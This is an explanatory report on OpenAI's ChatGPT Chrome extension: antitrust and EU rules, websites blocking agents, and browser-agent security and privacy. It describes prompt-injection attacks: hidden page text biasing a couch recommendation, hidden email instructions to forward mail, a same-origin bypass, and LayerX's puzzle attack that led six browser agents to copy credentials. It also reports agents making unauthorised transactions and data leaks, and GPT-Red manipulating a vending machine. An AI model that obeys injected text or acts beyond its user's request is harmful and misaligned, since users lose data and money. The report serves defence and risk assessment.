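On September 2, 2025, Judge Mehta refused to order Google to sell Chrome. He wrote that the government had "overreached," because Google hadn't used Chrome to impose any of the illegal restrictions. He restricted Google's contracts instead. Google can't, for example, pay phone makers to leave out competing search engines, browsers or AI products. It also has to share some search data with qualified competitors and let them use some of its search results.

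These remedies could help OpenAI in other ways, since the Justice Department's brief says that the data-sharing measures extend to AI companies that plan to compete with search engines. The measures took effect on February 3, 2026, but MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported in May that Google hadn't yet had to hand over any data. The committee in charge still had to settle the licence terms, privacy safeguards and eligibility criteria.

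The main remedies deal with the agreements that brought people to Google's search engine. None sets rules for how Google must treat a competitor's extension after people have chosen Chrome, which is when OpenAI's problem would begin.

Google is appealing the finding that it broke the law. Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported in February that the Justice Department and a group of states were appealing the limited remedies. The government's October 21 brief does not seek a sale of Chrome. Its only complaint is that Mehta should have considered more carefully whether to ban Google's payments for search placement. State officials made the same request, arguing that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google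 From Paying To Be Default*.

A payment ban might help OpenAI compete for a place in Safari or on Samsung phones, but it wouldn't help it in Chrome, because Google doesn't need to pay for a place in its own browser.

Outside groups have asked the appeals court for more. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, argued that independent ownership of Chrome "would open the distribution channel Google controls," according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). In its *Amicus Brief*, the American Economic Liberties Project asked the court to send the case back with instructions to reconsider a sale. Appeals courts normally decide only the questions the parties raise, so these requests are unlikely to succeed. OpenAI, Microsoft and the makers of Brave and Firefox also filed briefs.

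The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to prioritize the appeal so that it could hear arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government's October brief still listed the argument as unscheduled.

If Google shut out ChatGPT, OpenAI could bring its own antitrust case. American courts rarely force a company to help a competitor, but they have made exceptions. In a 1985 case about ski passes in Aspen, Colorado, the Supreme Court ruled against a dominant company that had ended a long-standing, profitable arrangement with a smaller competitor without a good business reason. OpenAI could argue that Google had done much the same. It would probably wait years for a final ruling. The government's case against Google began in 2020 and still doesn't have one.

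### European rules

The European Union's Digital Markets Act seems better suited to the problem because it imposes duties on very large technology companies, known as gatekeepers, without requiring regulators to prove an abuse first. The European Commission named Google a gatekeeper in September 2023 and included Chrome among the services the law covers.

The act's rules on browsers mostly concern how people choose them. TNW explains that Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to show a choice screen listing the main browsers, search engines or virtual assistants when someone first uses the relevant product. Browser choice screens appear on Android phones and iPhones. Atlas ran only on Macs, so these screens couldn't have helped it, and they can't help an extension because it isn't a browser.

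The proceedings that the Commission opened in January 2026 to press Google to admit rival assistants on Android rest on Article 6(7), not on Article 6(3) as TNW states. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other developers use the same operating system features that its own services use. It covers operating systems and virtual assistants, but not browsers. A similar rule for Chrome would give OpenAI what it needs, because Google would have to give ChatGPT whatever browser functions it gave Gemini. The act also requires fair access to app stores, but the Commission applied that requirement to Google Play and not to the Chrome Web Store.

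Europe's ordinary competition law may protect OpenAI better. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered Google's refusal to make Android Auto, its software for car screens, work with an Italian app for finding charging stations. The court held that such a refusal can be illegal, even if the app could survive without the platform, when a dominant company designed the platform for other developers to use. Chrome's extension system fits that description well. But the court accepted that a company can refuse if the app would endanger the platform's security, and Google would surely make that argument about an agent that can operate a user's bank account.

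Google would therefore face a serious legal risk in Europe if it banned ChatGPT's extension, and a smaller one if it tightened the rules for every agent. It has little reason to do either there for now, because it doesn't offer Gemini in Chrome in the EU.

### OpenAI's alternatives

If Google restricted the extension, OpenAI could first direct people to Edge, Brave, Opera or Vivaldi, where it already works. However, Belfiore (2026), in *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets*, points out that browsers based on Chromium can install extensions from the Chrome Web Store. If Google removed ChatGPT from that store, OpenAI would need another way to distribute it in those browsers too. This would be inconvenient but manageable, since Microsoft and Opera have their own stores.

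A change to Chromium would be harder to avoid. Companies that build other browsers on Chromium can keep a function that Google removes, but they have to maintain it themselves. During the move to Manifest V3, Vivaldi said it would support the older extensions only as long as the code stayed in Chromium. Brave promised to keep supporting just four of them, including uBlock Origin. OpenAI would have to persuade companies like these to keep a function that ChatGPT's extension needs, and Microsoft and Opera have AI assistants of their own.

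OpenAI's built-in browser and cloud browser don't need Google's permission, so they would continue to work if the extension disappeared, though users would have to sign in to their accounts again. Users would hardly notice the difference when researching public pages, but someone who wants ChatGPT to tidy 30 open tabs or work in an inbox would lose much more.

ChatGPT could also operate Chrome without an extension, through Computer Use. This gets in the user's way, but Google would find it difficult to block because the computer's operating system grants the permission. Apple and Microsoft could restrict it.

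OpenAI could also reopen Atlas, but it would still depend partly on Google, because Atlas relied on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code. That dependence was safer because Chromium's licence lets anyone keep using and changing the published code, and Google couldn't have stopped Atlas from giving ChatGPT full control of a page, as it can in Chrome.

OpenAI has several good fallbacks that cover most tasks, so the claim that it has none is the weakest part of the argument. But it built the extension to reach people in the browser where they already have their tabs and logins, and it has no other way to do that.

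### Websites can exclude agents too

Google could block ChatGPT, but so could website owners, who may not want agents on their sites. Owning a browser doesn't solve that problem. Perplexity had its own browser, Comet, when Amazon sued it over its shopping agent.

Amazon objected to Perplexity's Comet Assistant, an agent that shops in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts at their request. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the agent broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as AI. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' accounts, reasoning that Amazon hadn't given permission, even if the customers had.

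On August 4, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The federal law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation. After examining how Perplexity's agent works, the judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, with the agent as a tool. The agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon, and Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon directly.

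The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary people to criminal charges for using an agent. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) called the district court's decision "shockingly poor" and welcomed the reversal, but stressed that the reversal was narrow. The Ninth Circuit wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open claims based on contracts or other kinds of harm, and suggested that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or communicates directly with a website's servers.

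ChatGPT's extension and built-in browser also contact websites from the user's computer. The cloud browser contacts them from OpenAI's computers, the kind of arrangement Cooley considers riskier. The ruling therefore makes the extension more valuable to OpenAI and the cloud browser a less dependable fallback.

On September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon had amended its complaint and blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Amazon now says that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts something Perplexity told the appeals court. The August ruling rested on the court's understanding of how Comet communicates with Amazon, so new evidence about that could reopen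 the question.

Even if Perplexity wins, Amazon may still be able to act against Perplexity's customers. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. On his blog, which published McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users instead. A shop would probably hesitate to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

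Websites can also block agents by technical means. The cloud browser is the easiest to block because it identifies itself. An agent in the user's own Chrome is harder to distinguish from the user, though a website may detect unusually regular clicks. If many popular sites blocked agents, ChatGPT would lose access to those sites even if Google did nothing to restrict the extension.

### What OpenAI gets in return

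OpenAI accepts these risks to reach far more people. Chrome accounted for close to 70% of the world's web traffic in July 2026, according to figures Gizmodo cites from the analytics company Statcounter.

Statcounter's 70% figure for Chrome measures page views rather than people, so someone who opens 200 pages a day counts 20 times as much as someone who opens 10. The sample depends on which websites use Statcounter's tracking code, and some other Chromium-based browsers may be counted as Chrome because they identify themselves that way. The figure also includes phones, where Chrome doesn't normally support extensions. OpenAI's extension can't reach all of that 70%, but Chrome's computer users are still a far larger audience than the Mac owners who could install Atlas.

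The extension also requires much less of users than Atlas did. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it offered a week of higher ChatGPT usage limits to people who made it their default browser, Axios reported.

If Google cut off the extension, OpenAI would lose a convenient way to reach people, but users would keep their ChatGPT accounts, conversations and the desktop app, so the risk is reasonable. It would be much greater if OpenAI neglected its built-in browser because the extension was doing well, or if so many people came to depend on signed-in tabs that the alternatives no longer seemed adequate.

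A sudden ban is also the least likely way for Google to cause trouble, since it would be conspicuous and legally risky. Google could do more damage with less risk by giving new browser functions to Gemini first and delaying their release to extensions. ChatGPT would still work in Chrome, but its users would gradually find that Gemini worked better there.

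## Security and privacy when an agent uses your logins

An agent that reads web pages in a signed-in browser may follow instructions that a stranger has put on those pages. Even when this doesn't happen, the content the agent reads goes to the company that runs it.

### How a web page can misdirect an agent

One of OpenAI's sample requests has ChatGPT compare three couches in three tabs. One of the shops could use white text on a white background on its page to ask AI assistants to recommend its couch. The shopper wouldn't see the text, but ChatGPT could receive it along with the rest of the page. If ChatGPT followed the instruction, the shopper would get a biased recommendation and probably never find out why.

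Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because the user's request and the web page reach the model as a single stream of text (The Hacker News, 2026), and the model can't reliably tell which parts are instructions from the user. Developers train their models to treat web pages only as information. The models have become much better at this, but OpenAI and Anthropic still warn users about the risk.

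The couch shop's line is an indirect attack because the agent reads it while working for the user. In a direct attack, the person typing to the chatbot tries to override its developer's rules. People who use a browser agent mostly have to worry about indirect attacks, which succeed more often in OpenAI's tests, so a company's figure for direct attacks isn't very reassuring.

### What a successful attack can reach

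The hidden line about the couch does little harm because the agent is only comparing furniture. In a more serious example from Anthropic, someone asks Claude to draft replies to their email, and one message contains hidden instructions to forward the other messages to an attacker. The method is the same, but here the agent can read a mailbox and send out what it finds.

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents one site's pages from reading or changing another's unless the other site allows it. A malicious page in one tab therefore can't see the bank account open in the next. But an agent may be able to read and type in both pages, much as the user can.

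In late January and early February, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*) tested how seven browser assistants handled the separation between websites. They made a page that displayed content from a second site but couldn't read it. When they asked Atlas's agent to summarize the page, it included the second site's content and entered it in a form that belonged to the first site. They found the conditions for similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Comet, but didn't carry them out. The assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox could do less and had stronger protections.

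OpenAI declined the researchers' report because they hadn't shown a complete attack that included a working prompt injection. That objection is fair, and the study offers little evidence of how often injections succeed. But it does show that the browser's usual barriers may not help after one succeeds. Kohlbrenner concluded in a University of Washington announcement that "browser agents aren't ready for the public."

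If the agent runs in the user's everyday Chrome profile, a successful attack could reach any account still signed in there, including some the user has forgotten. Email is especially valuable to an attacker because many other services send password-reset links there.

A built-in browser may limit what an attacker can steal through prompt injection, because the attacker could use only the accounts the user has added there. This protection is weaker if the user has connected the assistant to Gmail through a plugin, since the agent could then reach the mailbox without a browser. A built-in browser doesn't make prompt injection less likely to work. Anthropic says its own carries the same risk as any other browser agent, and it uses the same safeguards there as in its Chrome extension.

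A cloud browser also keeps the agent away from the user's Chrome profile, and a hostile page opens on OpenAI's computer instead of the user's. But the cloud browser stays signed in to accounts after a task ends, and the user may be asleep or away when something goes wrong. This makes it a good choice for public pages and low-value accounts, but less suitable for accounts that can move money.

### The defences and what they can miss

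Site approvals limit where the agent goes. If hidden text on a shopping page sends ChatGPT to the user's bank, ChatGPT should ask before using the bank's site, unless the user has already approved it. Approval doesn't help when the hostile text is on an approved site. Webmail, shopping sites and shared documents all contain text from strangers, so even a site run by a company the user trusts can contain hostile text.

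Blocklists have the same gap, and they are also incomplete. Anthropic blocks Claude from adult sites and known pirate sites, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* says the company has probably missed some. Anthropic has also relaxed its rule on financial services, which it blocked by default during the 2025 pilot. Claude can now use financial sites after asking for permission.

Confirmations are meant to catch harmful actions on any site. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT asks before it makes a purchase, deletes data, changes account permissions, shares personal information or sends a message. Before sharing sensitive information, it must explain what it will share, where the information will go and why. It must ask even on websites the user has already approved, and text on a website doesn't count as the user's permission.

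These rules depend on ChatGPT recognising an action as sensitive and on the user reading the question before clicking "yes." OpenAI also gives the rules to the model as written instructions, so the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead decides when to ask the user.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, measured how much the rules help. OpenAI tested its models on tasks in realistic email, sales and project-management software, where ambiguous requests and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. The table gives the rates of unwanted outcomes.

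| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without the rules | GPT-5.6 Sol with the rules | GPT-6 Astra without the rules | GPT-6 Astra with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The rules made a large difference for the older model but a small one for Astra, which was already more careful. They didn't reduce Astra's data leaks at all. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ordinary tasks should go wrong less often. Still, a user who relies on being asked before every transaction could find that the agent has made one without asking.

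As a separate check, Anthropic uses a classifier, a model trained to sort things into categories, to compare each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out. If someone has asked for a summary of their email and Claude is about to forward a message to a stranger, the classifier should block it. Other detectors, which Anthropic calls probes, scan web pages and emails as Claude reads them and warn it about likely injections.

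The classifier is less useful when the harmful action looks like the one the user wanted. Suppose the user asks Claude to send a colleague a price comparison, and hidden text on a supplier's page changes one of the prices. Sending the message matches the request, so the classifier is unlikely to stop it. The couch recommendation is even harder to catch because Claude would only be giving an answer.

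How much the user sees of this depends on the setting they choose. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three:

- "Manually approve" normally asks the user about each action. In the older side panel, the user approves a plan instead.
- "Automatically approve," the default in the newer side panel, leaves most decisions to the classifier. If the classifier keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about each step.
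- "Skip all approvals" turns off both the questions and the automatic check.

Anthropic recommends closer supervision when a task involves money, important files or messages in the user's name. Whatever the setting, it forbids Claude from making purchases, creating accounts, permanently deleting files or following instructions from emails and web pages. The last rule protects against prompt injections only when Claude recognises them. Anthropic's safety page bars Claude from entering sensitive information on websites, but its permissions guide allows this if the user agrees.

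OpenAI describes a similar check for site tools, which work only in its built-in browser. Before using one, ChatGPT reviews whether the tool and the information it would receive fit the user's request. OpenAI presents this review as an addition to its standard browser safeguards, so clicks made through the extension may not all get it.

Google can build protections for Gemini's agent into Chrome itself. In December 2025, shortly before it launched auto browse, the company described a second model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so hidden text on the page can't influence it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, some of which it may read but not click or type on. Gemini needs the user's permission before it visits certain sensitive sites, such as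 banks.

Limiting which websites the agent can use is a good answer to the problem that Roesner and Kohlbrenner studied, though they still found the conditions for an attack in Gemini in Chrome a few weeks later. It helps less when the hostile text and the valuable information are on the same site, as in a mailbox. The second model doesn't see the page, so it may fail to detect that a reasonable-looking action is wrong. Google designed these protections for its own agent, and ChatGPT and Claude don't get them by running in Chrome.

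### Attack success rates

Anthropic has published results for its browser agent since the 2025 pilot, when it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them, according to *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*. In a smaller test of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

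Simon Willison, the independent researcher who coined "prompt injection," called the remaining 11.2% "catastrophic." In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) repeated an earlier prediction that the idea of an agent in a browser extension is "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely."

Attack success rates have since fallen. In a 2026 update, Anthropic reported that no attack from a test it first developed for the pilot had succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the probes and classifier. It replaced that test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. The new results count only attacks that reached the model, since Claude sometimes finished a task without opening the hostile content.

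| Claude model | Extra safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | None | 17.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Probes from November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Opus 5 | None | 3.8% |
| Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Current probes and classifier | 0.3% |

Most of the improvement came from the models. The early probes hardly helped Opus 4.5, whereas Opus 5 resisted most attacks without any probes. The current safeguards then stopped nearly all the remaining attacks. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that they were all in low-severity scenarios. This is strong evidence against the pessimism of 2025, but it comes from the company that makes the product, and real attackers can try methods that Anthropic's testers didn't think of.

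OpenAI's internal tests show a similar trend. Indirect attacks succeeded 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time, so the direct figure would greatly understate the risk to someone using a browser agent.

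Not every current model does as well as Astra. GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If OpenAI used the same test for both, Sol let through almost 14 times as many attacks as Astra. Users' plans determine which models they can use, so two people with the same extension may have different levels of protection.

OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, on a benchmark of 1,810 attacks covering coding, software tools and operating a computer. When an attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, at least one attempt succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

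The design of auto browse's defences seems sensible, but Google gave no attack success rate when it described them, so users can't judge from that description how well they work.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

The companies tested different things, so comparing Fable 5's 0.3% with Astra's 8.5% or 0.21% does not show whether Claude is safer.

An attacker who can put text in front of thousands of agents doesn't need a high success rate, because more attempts make it more likely that at least one will work. VentureBeat cites an Anthropic system card from February 2026 in which a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

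Whether an injection succeeds also depends on the attacker's skill. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find effective injections, then tested it against GPT-5.1 in scenarios that human testers had also tried. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). The human result alone would have made GPT-5.1 seem much safer than it was. GPT-Red also practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelled another customer's order.

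The same model can get different results on different tests. Without extra safeguards, Opus 5 scored 0% on Anthropic's old test and 3.8% on the new one. Anthropic's safety page lists a figure of less than 0.08% for Opus 4.8 against a collection of known techniques. These numbers help show whether a company is improving on its own test, but they don't measure an ordinary user's chance of losing data, which also depends on how often the user's agent meets a hostile page and what the agent can access when it does.

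### The test that caught six AI browsers

In June 2026, LayerX, which sells browser security software, published an attack it called "BioShocking." TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection* lists the targets as Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Claude's Chrome extension.

Each agent opened a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. This conditioned the agent to act as if normal rules didn't apply. The final step was to copy login details from a private code repository, and all six agents did so. None flagged this as a violation of its rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. LayerX had put a harmless text file in the repository, so nobody lost real passwords.

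LayerX told the companies about the problem between October 2025 and January 2026. Only OpenAI fixed it, in Atlas. Anthropic tried to patch its extension, but LayerX didn't consider the patch a working fix.

LayerX demonstrated a single method that worked on all six products, but it didn't measure how often the method worked, so the result doesn't mean a failure rate of 100%. LayerX also has a commercial interest in making AI browsers look dangerous. Still, the result is hard to dismiss, because very different products from different companies all failed to catch a request that any careful employee would have questioned. The test predates ChatGPT's extension and several of the models in Anthropic's newer results. Anthropic's current classifier is meant to stop this kind of unrequested action, but only a new independent test could show whether it does.

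### What the companies receive and keep

Even when an agent works as intended, it can create a privacy problem by sending a company more than the user meant to share. For example, OpenAI receives a user's medical bill when the user asks ChatGPT about it.

In its manual for the Codex version of the extension, OpenAI says it stores browser activity that becomes part of a conversation, including text from pages, screenshots, summaries and the actions the model requested. It says it doesn't keep a separate, complete record of what the agent does in Chrome. This is better than recording all the user's browsing, but a long task could still leave a detailed account of someone's inbox or finances in their ChatGPT history. OpenAI advises against including secrets unless a task requires them and the user is there to review each request.

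The user's ordinary ChatGPT and Codex data controls apply to this material. According to OpenAI, Atlas also had a switch, "Include web browsing," that controlled whether OpenAI could train its models on the pages a person visited. It was available only to people who already allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Someone moving from Atlas to the extension would therefore use the general training setting instead of the old switch.

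Browsing history carries a special risk because it covers much more than the current task. If ChatGPT searches the history for a couch the user saw last week, the relevant entries become part of the conversation. OpenAI warns that a malicious page could then make the agent more likely to copy those entries elsewhere. A user who can find the couch's page without ChatGPT has little reason to take that risk.

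The cloud browser runs on OpenAI's computers. In *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year*, Privacy Guides expects this to give the company direct access to users' browsing. But it also notes that Atlas was less private than its marketing implied. OpenAI advertised it as "End-to-End Encrypted," which normally means that only the people communicating can read the data, even though the company held a key to the data on its servers.

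Claude in Chrome raises similar issues. It takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and everything visible in them becomes part of the conversation. Just opening the side panel triggers a screenshot of the current tab. The newer side panel saves the conversation to the user's history and makes it available on their other devices, so Anthropic recommends not opening the panel on a page with private information.

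Anthropic's safety checks make it less likely that an attacker will steal the user's data, but they may also leave Anthropic with more of it. The software that reviews Claude's actions can see the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep another copy of that screenshot in its record of the check. This applies to both the built-in browser and the extension.

### What employers can control

A company has to consider what hundreds of employees might show an agent. It may also struggle to investigate a mistake, because security tools can't distinguish an employee's actions from the agent's, according to an article in CIO Influence that appears to be a security vendor's publicity.

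Employers can use OpenAI's rules for individual websites, which also cover uploads and downloads, to limit the damage in advance. Anthropic recommends that organisations with sensitive data use a short list of approved sites. Such a list keeps agents away from unfamiliar websites, but they could still encounter a hostile message in an approved mailbox.

Employers should also check the defaults, which have changed since August. Anthropic says Claude's built-in browser and the option to import cookies are now on for Enterprise customers unless their administrators have turned them off. If an administrator forbids imports, the change can take up to an hour to reach an app that is already running.

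Stricter rules apply to organisations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Both browser options are initially off. If an owner turns on the Chrome extension, Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default. Even then, Anthropic's agreement on handling patient data doesn't cover the extension, and the company recommends against using it on pages with regulated data.

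### Whether the extension is riskier than Atlas

Atlas already posed security risks. Its agent could use the accounts that a person had signed in to, and Atlas was the only product on which Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated their full proof of concept.

The Atlas agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other apps and files on the computer, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. On some sensitive sites, such as banks, it paused to make sure the user was watching. In logged-out mode, it could help with public pages without access to the user's accounts.

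The extension has fewer of these limits, and it connects to a desktop app that can work with files on the computer. It also runs in Chrome, where many people have saved logins over years. Someone who tried Atlas for a few tasks may have signed in to only a handful of sites.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly cautioned against Claude's extension because an extension can insert its own code into web pages. They didn't test ChatGPT's extension, but it also has permission to change data on every website, so the same concern probably applies.

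OpenAI's newer models are much better at resisting prompt injections, so an attack on the extension is less likely to succeed than an attack on Atlas was in early 2026. OpenAI could have put the same models in Atlas, so this improvement isn't a benefit of the move. Because of the move, however, users no longer depend on OpenAI for a whole browser's security updates. If they don't sign in to anything in the built-in browser, it can do much the same job as Atlas's logged-out mode.

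On balance, moving from Atlas to the extension increased the potential damage for people who let ChatGPT act in their everyday Chrome profile. It probably lowered the risk for people who use the built-in browser for most tasks and Chrome only when they need an existing login. OpenAI can now offer the riskier arrangement to far more people than had access to Atlas.

Users can avoid much of that risk by creating a separate Chrome profile that isn't signed in to their email, bank or medical accounts, as Anthropic recommends for its own extension. A small business, for example, could install ChatGPT's extension only in a profile signed in to its supplier's website and nothing else.
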